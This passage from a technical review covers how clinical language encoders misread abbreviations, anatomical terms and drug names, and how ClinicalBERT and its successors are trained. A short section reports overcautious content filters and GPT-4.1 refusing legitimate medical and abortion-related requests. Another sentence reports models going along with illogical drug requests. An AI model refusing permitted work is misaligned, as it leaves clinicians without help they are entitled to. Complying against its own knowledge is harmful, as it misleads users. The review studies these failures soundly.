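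Encoders can also accept a wrong expansion because part of it fits. Chopard and colleagues fine-tuned general BERT on 16 million examples made from PubMed abstracts, where it reached an F1 of 95%. When they used it to interpret acronyms in knee radiology reports, it accepted every correct expansion, but at best 59% of the expansions it accepted were correct. For "MCL", the medial collateral ligament, it also accepted "medial condyle", which is part of a bone. Chopard and colleagues suggest that masked language modelling trains BERT to predict words that fit the context, so one matching word can count as evidence for the whole phrase.

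A biomedical encoder can miss an abbreviation even when the text defines it. In an example from *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, BioBERT marked "anterior infarction" as a disease but missed the abbreviation "ANT-MI", which followed in brackets.

Large generative models can often expand an abbreviation without a list of candidates. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested several on 5,887 examples from the Minnesota set and on MedLingo, a set of 100 questions that give very little context for jargon taken from MIMIC notes. The best open model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, scored 76% on the Minnesota examples and 83% on MedLingo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested only on MedLingo, scored 96%. Much stronger models have replaced both, so these scores are a lower bound on what generative models can do in late 2026.

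Jia and colleagues estimated how often public training collections used each abbreviation in its clinical sense, and found that this frequency correlated with a model's accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72. Raw counts gave weaker correlations, because many pages that contain both "CA" and "cancer" use "CA" for California. An abbreviation's frequency in hospital notes is a poor guide to its frequency online. Clinicians wrote "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes. In Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, only about 12 documents use it in that sense, and every model in the study except Claude got it wrong.

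Different senses of a term also appear on different kinds of website. Research publications supplied 92% of the sampled documents in which "BM" meant bone marrow, while patient forums supplied 56% of those in which it meant breast milk. Training on PubMed alone would therefore strengthen the bone marrow sense much more than the breast milk sense.

Rare abbreviations and ambiguous abbreviations pose separate difficulties. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* tested an 80-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model. On the Minnesota set, the model correctly expanded 99.9% of the unambiguous abbreviations it detected and 94.9% of the ambiguous ones. On MIMIC notes, its performance did not depend on how rare an abbreviation was.

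Further medical training helped some generative models but not others. MeLLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model trained further on medical text that included MIMIC notes, scored 84% on MedLingo, compared with 61% for the original. MeLLaMA had an advantage because the MedLingo questions come from notes from the same hospital as MIMIC. OpenBioLLM, built on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, scored 80%, slightly below its base model's 83%.

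Developers can combine the two kinds of model by having a generative model expand abbreviations before another model reads the text. *ACE-ICD* (2025) uses expansions from openly available generative models as extra training data for software that assigns diagnosis codes. But the benefit to later steps may be small. *Automatically disambiguating medical acronyms with ontology-aware deep learning* expanded the abbreviations in emergency notes from a children's hospital, and a model that predicted which tests each patient received improved only from 78.09% to 78.51%.

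### Anatomical terms

Several parts of the body share a name with something more familiar. "Calf" also means a young cow, "pupil" a schoolchild, and "temple" a place of worship. "Trunk" can mean the torso, part of a tree, an elephant's nose or a large case. "Temporal" is ambiguous even within medicine, because it refers to the temple in "temporal artery" and to time in "the temporal pattern of a fever".

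The everyday senses of "calf" and "pupil" are probably much more common in general text than the anatomical ones, so the sense-frequency problem should apply to them. But clinicians tend to use anatomical words in set phrases, such as "calf tenderness", "temporal lobe" and "pupils equal and reactive", which also appear on public medical pages. One neighbouring word is often enough to identify the sense. Confusion is more likely in a terse entry such as "trunk clear", an invented example that could mean the torso has no rash.

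No published study appears to have measured how often general or clinical encoders misread these words. Sung and colleagues used a test set of research abstracts that contains ambiguous terms other than abbreviations, but they evaluated only its 106 acronyms. BERT's confusion of a condyle with a ligament is a measured anatomical error, but it came from an acronym.

There is slightly more evidence about content filters, which are classifiers that check the text going into or out of a generative model and can block it. Microsoft offers a filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm with its Azure OpenAI service. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI's content management policy triggered wrongly*, quotes a definition of the sexual category that begins with "language related to anatomical organs and genitals". Read literally, this would cover most notes from a gynaecology or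 urology clinic. The definition does not show how often the filter blocks such notes, and Microsoft tells customers to run their own tests.

*RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information on social media, contains a clear case of a filter applying the wrong sense of a word. OpenAI's moderation model flagged questions like "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence, though the word "pregnant" should have made it clear that the baby was kicking. Another filter in the study, Llama Guard, mostly flagged answers as "specialized advice". It may have interpreted the text correctly, since most answers to medical questions contain medical advice, but the category was too broad for the setting.

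Other reported blocks also concern the topic more than an ambiguous word. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, given the same prompt about the article "Abortion" 100 times, refused explicitly 88 times and less directly the other 12. In *Azure OpenAI* (2025), Müller, a developer of dictation software for doctors, complained that Microsoft's filter kept blocking psychologists' notes because they mentioned self-harm, even after a request for an exemption. In *Open AI double-standard and hypocrisy in "sensitive" content policy*, a user on OpenAI's forum objected that ChatGPT would discuss male genital measurements for surgical purposes but not female ones. The post's explanation of the policy came from ChatGPT, which is not a reliable source on OpenAI's rules. Individual complaints like these show that such blocks happen but give no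 error rate.

Filtering can also affect a model before it is in use, by removing text from its training data. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of C4, a large collection of web pages, which found that filtering had disproportionately removed some kinds of content, including some about health. A model trained on what remains would have fewer chances to learn the clinical uses of words in the removed text. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes encoders worse at interpreting anatomical terms.

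### Drug names

Most medicines have a chemical name, a generic name and a brand name. Global Health NOW's *Why do prescription drugs have such crazy names* (2024) gives the example of 2-(4-isobutylphenyl) propionic acid, which has the generic name ibuprofen and is sold under brand names such as Advil. A generic name has to include a stem, usually at the end, that indicates what the drug does or contains. The stem "-profen" marks ibuprofen and ketoprofen as anti-inflammatory painkillers, and the first part of each name tells them apart.

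Drug names can cause confusion even when they don't resemble people's names. A brand name and a generic name can look unrelated but refer to the same drug, as Lasix and furosemide do, and two generic names can look alike but refer to different drugs.

Text written for patients may contain a different mix of drug names from text written for clinicians. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined answers from generative models to clinicians, caregivers and patients. Among answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of those to clinicians included the brand name Zoloft, compared with 35.3% of those to patients. For lisdexamfetamine, a drug for attention deficit disorder, the brand name Vyvanse was common in both groups, at 67.1% for clinicians and 85.0% for patients.

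#### Swapping one name for another

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested whether generative models treat a drug's brand and generic names as equivalent. With the help of physicians, they swapped the names in two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. The correct answers stayed the same, but the models' scores consistently fell by 1% to 10%.

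The drop may reflect memorised test questions rather than a failure to connect the two names. Gallifant and colleagues found that widely used training collections contained some of the test questions. A model that had partly memorised a question would do worse once its wording changed, even if it could match Advil to ibuprofen. In that case, the original scores were too high, and the scores after the swap are closer to the model's real ability.

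Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, ran a similar test on encoders. They fine-tuned BERT and BioBERT to find the names of chemicals and diseases in research abstracts. Software then replaced names in the test sentences with synonyms or closely related terms, such as "vitamin E" for "alpha-tocopherol". The F1 scores were as follows:

| Test set | BERT, original names | BERT, synonyms | BioBERT, original names | BioBERT, synonyms |
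|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, BC5CDR | 0.887 | 0.738 | 0.937 | 0.770 |
| Chemicals and drugs, BC4CHEMD | 0.808 | 0.598 | 0.919 | 0.678 |
| Diseases, BC5CDR | 0.816 | 0.336 | 0.863 | 0.366 |
| Diseases, NCBI | 0.771 | 0.583 | 0.887 | 0.683 |

BioBERT scored higher than BERT throughout, but its biomedical training did not make it less sensitive to a change of name. Both models lost about the same share of their scores. On the two chemical datasets, BioBERT lost 18% and 26%, and BERT lost 17% and 26%. Biomedical training helped more with typing errors. On the first chemical dataset, random keyboard slips reduced BERT's score to 0.563 but BioBERT's only to 0.745.

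The encoders could learn to handle synonyms. When Araujo and colleagues included sentences with synonyms in the fine-tuning data, BioBERT scored 0.910 and 0.923 on the altered chemical sets. The test is limited as evidence about brand names because the software sometimes chose a related term that was not a true synonym, and the task only required recognising that a phrase names a chemical, not which one.

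#### Guessing from the ending

Similar generic names cause a different kind of error. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names by attaching real endings to made-up beginnings, such as "dimicillin". They asked ten generative models what each drug was, or whether it would treat a given condition. The models often described dimicillin as an antibiotic, presenting a reasonable guess from "-cillin" as fact. Some also accepted "tablecillin" as a medicine. The models were more cautious about names like "dimiglimto", in which the ending was also invented.

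Mo and colleagues then measured how far the ending explains a model's answers about 653 real drugs. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right definition. For each drug, they compared the real name with one that keeps only the real ending and one that is entirely invented:

ending score = average of [p(real ending only) − p(all invented)] / [p(real name) − p(all invented)].

A score near 1 means the ending alone has about the same effect as the full name. A score near 0 means the ending alone has almost no effect, so the model must be using the rest of the name or the name as a whole.

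In a multiple-choice test of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the ending of the drug's name was the main influence on the model's answer for 120 drugs, and the whole name was for 115. For 384 drugs, the model did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that, across both kinds of question tested, the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs and depended on the name's ending for another 12% to 18%.

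Relying on the ending of a drug's name works well when the question is about the drug's class. OLMo chose the right definition for 86.6% of the drugs for which it relied on the ending, almost as often as for those it recognised by the whole name (88.2%). The shortcut's weakness showed in free-form answers, where OLMo described the antihistamine antazoline using the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug with the same ending. Antazoline's ending score was 2.27, so an invented "-azoline" name moved the model's answer more than the real name did.

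Medical training did not solve the problem. Meditron3, a medically trained version of Qwen 2.5, treated nearly every string as a real drug when asked whether it would help with a condition. Asking models to explain their choices did little to expose the problem either. When Mo and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 to explain its choices for 70 real drugs on which models relied on the name's ending, it both picked the right definition and mentioned the ending in only 3 cases. A medical setting can mislead models even when a name has no real drug ending. *Drug or Pokémon?* (2026), by Henry, Smith and colleagues, found that models mistook Pokémon names for real drugs when these appeared in medication lists.

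Mo and colleagues did not test encoders, so their percentages do not apply to BERT or ClinicalBERT. They also found no significant link between reliance on endings and how the tokenizer split the names, which makes it harder to predict an encoder's result from its vocabulary. The effect of relying on endings would depend on the task. An encoder that marks every word ending in "-cillin" as a drug will usually be right, even for a drug it has not seen. But if a system uses the encoder's vectors to match a name to one entry in a drug database, relying on the ending could make it choose a different drug from the same class.

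The names of traditional Chinese medicines can also mislead language models. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight generative models for the ingredients of 220 of these medicines. The models often took the name literally, or listed an herb from the name and then added common ones. Liquorice is an ingredient of 55 of the 220 medicines, but one model that specialised in Chinese medicine listed it for 153. The open models all had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the one commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

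### Missing senses and missing knowledge

A model can misread abbreviations, anatomical terms and drug names without any sign of failure, because the written form already suggests a plausible reading. The causes and remedies differ across the three types. One way to tell the causes apart is to replace the term with an unambiguous equivalent. If the model then answers correctly, it had learned the facts but had not linked the original term to the right sense.

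By this test, most of the abbreviation errors come from a missing sense. A model that fails on "AVSS" can probably interpret "afebrile, vital signs stable", and BlueBERT needed only five local documents to choose the right expansion of "PA". The filter that flagged the baby's kicking as violence made the same kind of error, as does a model that can interpret "furosemide" but not its brand name, "Lasix". A list of local abbreviations, a table of brand names or a few labelled examples can supply the missing connection between term and meaning.

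The names antazoline and New Snow Tablets are not ambiguous, so rewriting them would not help a model that lacks the facts about these drugs and infers them from the name. Such a model needs more training or access to a reference. Li and colleagues gave a general model with 8 billion parameters the ten most relevant entries from the Chinese pharmacopoeia for each question. Its accuracy at checking lists of ingredients rose from about 50%, which is chance level, to 82%.

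Some errors come from neither gap. *When helpfulness backfires* used 550 matched pairs of brand and generic drug names and found that generative models complied with illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. An encoder cannot fail this way because it takes no instructions, but a generative model later in the same pipeline can.

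## How ClinicalBERT and its successors are adapted

Researchers can teach an encoder many clinical senses at once by training it on medical text. ClinicalBERT and most of its successors use continued pretraining, which resumes masked language modelling on that text and needs no labels. Other encoders train from scratch on medical text or learn from lists of synonyms and codes.

### How continued pretraining changes a word's vector

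Continued pretraining minimises the same loss as the original training, the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x̃) over the hidden positions, but the passages now come from medical text. To calculate p, the model compares its output vector at the hidden position, hᵢ, with a stored vector e(w) for every entry w in the vocabulary. In simplified form,

p(w | x̃) = exp(hᵢ · e(w)) / Σ exp(hᵢ · e(v)), summed over all entries v.

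Suppose the program hides "discharge" in "scant discharge from sternal wound", and a general encoder gives the right word a probability of 0.02 (an invented figure). This adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss. For the output vector, the direction of steepest improvement is

e(discharge) − Σ p(v) · e(v),

which is the vector of the right word minus the probability-weighted average of the model's guesses. The output therefore moves towards "discharge" and away from the words the model wrongly expected. If similar examples raise the probability to 0.6, the loss at this position falls to about 0.5.

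When the program hides "discharge", the model learns which contexts the word fits. The vector for a visible "discharge" changes mainly when the program hides a neighbouring word. To fill the gap in "scant discharge from sternal ___", the model uses the vector for "discharge" through its attention weights. The correction passes back through those weights to the layers that produced the vector, making the vector more useful for predicting words about wounds. In "discharge home ___", the same word has to help predict a day of the week. Because the two contexts require different predictions, training tends to push the word's two vectors apart in the later layers.

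Both senses of "discharge", leaving hospital and a release of fluid, still share one starting vector, which training adjusts each time the word occurs. If notes use the word for leaving hospital far more often than for fluid, the vector moves mostly towards that sense, which would explain the word's nearest neighbours in ClinicalBERT.

When a word is split into pieces, such as "na-lo-xon-e", and only one piece is hidden during training, the model can often predict it from the other three without using the rest of the sentence. Whole-word masking prevents this by hiding all the pieces together. It raised PubMedBERT's average score on biomedical tests from 79.62 to 81.16, according to Gu and colleagues, though about half of that gain came from one small test set.

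In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) found that general BERT correctly predicted 49.5% of the hidden tokens in MIMIC-III notes, while a version with continued pretraining on such notes predicted 85.7%. The test notes came from the same hospital as the training notes, so some of the improvement probably reflects local templates and stock phrases. The researchers also compared the trained model's vectors with physicians' similarity ratings for 30 pairs of medical terms and found a correlation of 0.670, compared with 0.553 for Word2Vec, an older method with fixed word vectors. They gave no figure for general BERT, so the comparison does not show how much pretraining on clinical notes contributed.

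### Keeping or replacing the vocabulary

An encoder that continues training from BERT normally keeps BERT's vocabulary. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) kept it so that they could reuse BERT's weights and existing software could switch easily between the two models. BERT's vocabulary splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces, but they reasoned that the model could still learn what the pieces mean together. In their tests, one billion words of PubMed text already worked well, and scores mostly kept improving up to 4.5 billion.

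The main recipes compare as follows:

| Encoder | Starting point | Vocabulary | Medical training text | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT v1.1 | BERT | BERT's | PubMed abstracts, 4.5 billion words | 1 million steps; 23 days on 8 GPUs |
| PubMedBERT | None | New, from PubMed | PubMed abstracts, 3.2 billion words | 62,500 larger steps; 5 days on 16 GPUs |
| ClinicalBERT | BERT or BioBERT | BERT's | About 2 million MIMIC-III notes | 150,000 steps; 17 to 18 days on 1 GPU |
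| Clinical ModernBERT | Finished ModernBERT | ModernBERT's, plus clinical tokens | Abstracts, MIMIC-IV notes and codes, 13 billion tokens | 150,000 steps |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | ModernBERT before its final training stage | ModernBERT's | Articles and 20 clinical datasets, 53.5 billion tokens | Two phases; 4 days on 8 GPUs for the smaller version |

Switching to a medical vocabulary usually means training a new model from scratch, because the old model's stored vectors correspond to entries in the old vocabulary. Gu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since general weights may always have some influence on a model that starts from them. In their tests, a version of PubMedBERT with half the usual training averaged 80.23, almost the same as BioBERT. It used half as much computing as BioBERT, if BioBERT's total includes BERT's original training. But BERT's weights are free to download,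 so in practice continuing from BERT doesn't require repeating that training.

Training from scratch also requires a lot of text. PubMed has enough, but Gu and colleagues put the MIMIC notes used for ClinicalBERT at only 0.5 billion words. Larger hospital archives make training from scratch feasible. *Multilingual BERT Language Model for Medical Tasks* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes MedRoBERTa.nl, which Dutch researchers trained this way on records from two Amsterdam medical centres.

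*MedicalBERT* (2025) describes a middle route, in which a model starts with BERT's weights but uses a vocabulary learned from PubMed. The developers aligned this vocabulary with BERT's tokenizer so that its entries matched the model's stored vectors. They then trained the model on research articles and clinical notes.

### ClinicalBERT and its namesake

Alsentzer and colleagues used a standard procedure because they wanted to provide a public model, not a new method. They took about 2 million notes of 15 types from MIMIC-III, divided them into sections, and split the sections into sentences with software designed for scientific text. They made five copies of the text and hid 15% of the tokens in each, up to 20 per passage, choosing different tokens for each copy.

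Each training step used 32 passages of at most 128 tokens, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Training stopped after 150,000 steps because doubling that number made no significant difference on later tasks. The project, including text preparation, took 17 to 18 days on one graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory.

The clinical training was brief by the standards of other encoders. It covered at most

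150,000 × 32 × 128 ≈ 614 million tokens,

which is less than one full pass through MIMIC-III, since Sounack and colleagues count about 1.05 billion tokens in that collection. BioBERT v1.1 processed up to 98 billion tokens of PubMed text, about 160 times as many. The short passages also prevented ClinicalBERT from learning connections between distant parts of a note.

ClinicalBERT is a family of four models. Two started from BERT and two from BioBERT, and in each pair one was trained on all notes and the other only on discharge summaries. Later studies often use the version that started from BioBERT and was trained on all notes, released online as Bio_ClinicalBERT. Comparing this version with general BERT measures the combined effect of training on research articles and clinical notes. Only the versions that started from BERT isolate the effect of the notes in such a comparison.

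Huang and colleagues released another ClinicalBERT in the same month, April 2019, so "ClinicalBERT" in a paper may refer to either model. They started from BERT and trained it for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 passages of 128 tokens, then another 100,000 on batches of 8 passages of 512 tokens. In total, the model processed up to 1.2 billion tokens, about twice as many as the other ClinicalBERT.

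Huang and colleagues designed ClinicalBERT to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and kept the test admissions out of its pretraining. Alsentzer and colleagues, who trained a separate set of clinical BERT models, left notes that also appeared in their test tasks in the pretraining data, because they expected such a small share of the text to have a negligible effect.

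### Training on synonyms and codes

Masked language modelling gives two names for a drug similar representations only if the text uses them in similar contexts. In *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020) instead trained an encoder, SapBERT, directly on synonyms. The synonyms came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection of medical vocabularies that gives each concept a code and lists its names. The training list had 9.7 million English entries, including brand names of drugs, so SapBERT could learn from pairs like Lasix and furosemide.

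SapBERT reads each name by itself and produces one vector. During training, a program compares an anchor name a with another name for the same concept, p, and the name of a different concept, n. It keeps only the hard cases, where the wrong name is closer to the anchor by at least a margin λ:

distance(a, p) ≥ distance(a, n) + λ.

For hydroxychloroquine, the spelling variant "Hydroxychlorochin" is easy, while the brand name "Plaquenil" and the abbreviation "HCQ" are hard. With S as the cosine similarity between two vectors, the loss for each anchor is

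(1/α) log[1 + Σ exp(α(S(a, n) − ε))] + (1/β) log[1 + Σ exp(−β(S(a, p) − ε))],

where the first sum covers the wrong names, the second covers the synonyms, and α, β and ε are fixed settings. The first term falls as wrong names move away from the anchor, and the second falls as synonyms move closer. Selecting hard cases matters a great deal. Without it, accuracy at matching health terms from social media to the right concept fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

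This training took about five hours. On disease names from research abstracts, it raised general BERT's accuracy from 67.6% to 91.6% and PubMedBERT's from 77.8% to 92.0%, reducing the advantage of biomedical pretraining from 10.2 percentage points to 0.4. On health terms from social media, both models improved by 19.1 points, so PubMedBERT kept its 6.4-point lead. Skipping biomedical pretraining therefore lowers accuracy only slightly on some matching tasks, provided that the encoder is trained on the synonyms.

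SapBERT's main limitation is that it learns from names without context. It helps when a concept has several names, but it can't separate the meanings of an ambiguous name. "MS", for example, gets the same vector whether it stands for multiple sclerosis or mental status. *UBERT* (2022) describes UmlsBERT as adding concepts to masked language modelling instead. The model learns to use the surrounding sentence to predict any word that UMLS links to the same concept as the hidden word.

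Lee, Wu and Chiang used templates to turn each diagnosis, drug or procedure code and its official description into a sentence, then added these sentences to Clinical ModernBERT's training text. In a two-dimensional plot, Clinical ModernBERT grouped diagnosis codes by disease category more clearly than ModernBERT did. The researchers attribute this to the code descriptions, but Clinical ModernBERT, unlike ModernBERT, was also trained on PubMed abstracts and MIMIC notes, which could explain the difference too. The plot also used descriptions from the training text, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar wording.

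### The ModernBERT successors

Sounack and colleagues trained BioClinical ModernBERT on 50.7 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts and full-text articles and 2.8 billion tokens from 20 clinical datasets. In the first phase, the model made about three passes through all of this text mixed together, or 160.5 billion tokens, with 30% of tokens hidden. In the second phase, it made three more passes through the clinical datasets alone, with 15% hidden. The lower rate worked better for this phase in their trials. Passages could be up to 8,192 tokens long, enough to fit most notes whole.

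They did not start from the finished ModernBERT. At each training step, the weights θ change by

θ(new) = θ − η · g,

where g is the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. ModernBERT's developers first raised the learning rate, then held it steady for most of training, and finally reduced it so that the weights could settle. A finished model has therefore settled on general text. To teach it a new domain, developers have to raise the learning rate again, which can make training unstable.

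Sounack and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a copy saved just before the reduction. They continued at the same steady rate on medical text, then reduced it during the clinical phase, so the weights settled on notes instead of general text. For the smaller model, the rate followed

η(t) = η₀ · (1 − √(t/T)),

where η₀ is the steady rate, t is the time since the reduction began, and T is its total length. Half the reduction happens in the first quarter of the phase.

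The final clinical phase appears to have helped. The researchers also trained a version that skipped it and instead made another pass through the 50.7 billion biomedical tokens. That version did consistently worse in their tests, even though the clinical phase was only about 8.4 billion tokens. Most of those tests used clinical text, so the result supports clinical training for clinical tasks but not for medical language in general.

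Lee, Wu and Chiang built Clinical ModernBERT by training the finished ModernBERT on a further 13 billion tokens, lowering the share of hidden tokens from 30% to 15% during training. They hid medical terms, such as drug and procedure names, more often than other words. The resulting model predicted 63.3% of hidden tokens correctly, compared with 48.8% for a version trained without this preference. The comparison is fair only if both versions had to predict the same tokens, because some words are much easier to guess than others.

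Lee, Wu and Chiang write that their model's training began with passages of 128 tokens, while Sounack and colleagues say the whole run used that length and warn that the model may miss long-range connections. Sounack and colleagues also found that the released model's settings matched the older BERT design. Its speed fell from 86,200 tokens per second on 512-token passages to 28,800 on 8,192-token passages, while ModernBERT's fell only from 76,200 to 71,100.

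BioClinical ModernBERT beat Clinical ModernBERT on all five tasks that Sounack and colleagues tested. This does not prove that resuming training before the learning rate falls is better, because the two models also differ in the amount of training text, the passage length and apparently the architecture.

### Encoders from 2025 and 2026, and other languages

*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) continued the pretraining of BioClinical ModernBERT to study the effect of duplicate passages in machine-generated clinical text. The main runs used 40,000 steps of 32 passages, each up to 256 tokens long. The total is at most 328 million tokens, about half of ClinicalBERT's clinical training. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from temporarily changing the training objective so that an encoder predicts the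 next token, as generative models do.

For French, *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) introduces DoctoBERT-fr and DoctoModernBERT-fr. DoctoBERT-fr was trained on 500 billion tokens from a broad mix of text, then on 200 billion from the biomedical and clinical parts of that mix. DoctoModernBERT-fr's training also ended with those parts, so both models, like BioClinical ModernBERT, were trained last on the text closest to medical use. The French models have vocabularies of 32,000 and 50,000 entries.

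English medical encoders, even new ones, can work poorly in another language. In the same paper, BioClinical ModernBERT scored 44.7 on one French test of finding medical terms, while the much older BioBERT scored 58.8.

Luo and colleagues tested whether clinical notes are more useful than other Dutch medical text for adapting a language model. They continued training multilingual BERT, originally trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on 63.6 million tokens of notes from a Rotterdam hospital. They trained a second version on 55.7 million tokens of Dutch Wikipedia articles on medicine and documents from the European Medicines Agency. The task was to decide from a patient's notes whether to recommend an HIV test, with a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The original model scored 0.412, the version trained on medical articles and agency documents 0.437, and the version trained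 on notes 0.469.

So the extra training on notes helped about twice as much as training on a similar amount of other medical text. The test notes probably came from the same hospital as the training notes, so familiar local phrasing may account for some of the difference.

Training on Dutch notes did not reliably help in other languages. It raised F1 by 0.4 and 0.9 points on two Spanish tests of finding medical terms. On a Romanian test, F1 fell from 73.5 to 71.8, which was not a significant change, while training on Romanian biomedical text raised it to 76.8. Hospitals that work in less common languages still seem to need medical text in their own language, though it doesn't have to be patient notes.

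### Forgetting earlier domains

Continued pretraining can make an encoder worse on the text it was originally trained on, because the training loss measures only its predictions on the new text. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

ClinicalBERT shows some signs of forgetting. On Gu and colleagues' biomedical tests, BERT averaged 75.86, BioBERT 80.34 and ClinicalBERT 77.29. On these figures, training on clinical notes removed about two thirds of what BioBERT had gained from PubMed.

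That estimate is probably too high. Nearly three quarters of the drop comes from two small question-answering sets. ClinicalBERT also probably started from an earlier release of BioBERT than v1.1, the one in this comparison. Alsentzer and colleagues describe BioBERT as trained on both abstracts and full articles, but v1.1 was not trained on both. On ChemProt, a test of identifying chemical-protein interactions described in PubMed abstracts, ClinicalBERT scored 88.3 and BioBERT 89.5.

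Mixing old and new text can limit forgetting. Sounack and colleagues included clinical notes in their first phase so that the all-clinical second phase would be less of a change. After the second phase, the smaller model's ChemProt score fell from 90.2 to 89.9, while the larger model's rose from 90.5 to 90.8. Both models evidently kept their ability to do this task, but the test is not very sensitive to lost biomedical knowledge, since ModernBERT, with no special medical training, scored 89.5, the same as the biomedical encoder BioBERT.

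These tests also do not show whether clinical training makes a model worse at recognizing the everyday senses of words. This loss might matter little for surgical notes but more for messages from patients, who can write "I'm feeling positive" without meaning a test result.

### Dependence on one hospital

The clinical notes used to train ClinicalBERT came from MIMIC, a database from one Boston medical centre. Alsentzer and colleagues acknowledge that care differs between institutions and that notes from several might improve the model considerably. A model trained on one hospital's records learns that hospital's abbreviations, templates and habits of description, along with any associations in the records between patient groups and treatment. MIMIC also replaces names with blanks, which makes the model less suited to finding real names.

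BioClinical ModernBERT uses 20 datasets but still depends heavily on MIMIC, which supplies nearly all of its clinical text. Most of the rest is a collection of American chest X-ray reports, which Sounack and colleagues count at about 61 million tokens. The other 17 datasets add roughly 10 million tokens, or a third of 1% of the clinical text, and some of them contain exam questions or simulated consultations instead of patient records. Training makes six passes through the clinical text, all with this same imbalance.

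A newer architecture does not by itself make a model work better in other hospitals. *TabiBERT* (2025) reports that, in an earlier comparison on Japanese radiology reports, ModernBERT trained and ran faster than BERT and was about as accurate on reports like those in its training data, but generalised less well to reports from other collections.

Huang and colleagues recommend that hospitals retrain their model on local notes before using it. The Dutch experiment suggests that a single hospital could do this, since 63.6 million tokens and one modern graphics processor were enough for a measurable gain. Local training would teach the model the hospital's abbreviations and phrasing, but the model would then depend on that hospital's notes instead of Boston's.

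## What a general encoder costs after fine-tuning

Training an encoder on clinical notes requires restricted data and days of computing. A general encoder needs neither, and fine-tuning on labelled examples may teach it much of what it lacks. The cost of skipping adaptation is the difference that remains afterwards:

cost = score of the adapted encoder − score of the general encoder,

where both encoders have the same design and size, and developers fine-tune both on the same labelled examples. A negative cost means that the general encoder did better.

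Scores near 100 leave little room for improvement, so it helps to compare the cost with the general encoder's shortfall:

share of shortfall removed = cost / (100 − score of the general encoder).

By this measure, a gain from 94 to 95 is as large as one from 50 to 58.3, since each removes about a sixth of the gap to 100.

Many published comparisons do not isolate the cost of skipping domain adaptation. When Sounack and colleagues tested how well encoders recognise patients' conditions in MIMIC notes, ClinicalBERT scored 25.8 and BioClinical ModernBERT scored 58.1. Both are clinical encoders, so most of the 32-point gap must come from differences other than domain adaptation. BioClinical ModernBERT can process longer passages, has a newer design and was trained on far more text.

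A general encoder with a newer design can outperform one trained on biomedical text. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) compared six fine-tuned encoders on classifying data from ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. ModernBERT, a general encoder, did best on every measure, ahead of the biomedical encoder BioBERT. This result helps in choosing between the two models, but it does not isolate the effect of biomedical training because their designs also differ.

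### The 2019 results

Alsentzer and colleagues came close to a matched comparison, since all their models share BERT's design and size. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks, including MedNLI, which pairs a sentence from a MIMIC-III note with a statement written by a doctor. The model classifies whether the statement follows from the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a sentence describing a clear chest X-ray contradicts the statement "Chest x-ray showed infiltrates".

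The other four tasks came from i2b2, a series of public challenges based on hospital notes. Two involve marking clinical concepts, such as problems, tests and treatments, and two involve de-identification. The table gives accuracy for MedNLI and F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the i2b2 tasks.

| Task | BERT | ClinicalBERT, from BERT | BioBERT | ClinicalBERT, from BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 77.6 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
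| Concepts, i2b2 2010 | 83.5 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Concepts, i2b2 2012 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| De-identification, i2b2 2006 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| De-identification, i2b2 2014 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 92.5 |

On MedNLI's 1,422 test pairs, BERT made about 319 errors, BioBERT 273, and the ClinicalBERT that started from BioBERT 246. Training on both research articles and clinical notes therefore reduced the number of errors by about 23% compared with BERT.

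Further training on research articles alone helped BERT about as much as further training on clinical notes alone. On MedNLI, BioBERT, which was trained on no clinical notes, matched the ClinicalBERT that started from BERT, and it scored slightly higher on both concept tasks. General BERT's main weakness on these tasks may therefore have been with medical language in general rather than with the way clinicians write. Training on notes was more efficient, though, because ClinicalBERT's extra training was far shorter than BioBERT's.

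Some of these differences could be due to chance. For an accuracy p on n test pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.776 × 0.224 / 1,422) ≈ 0.011,

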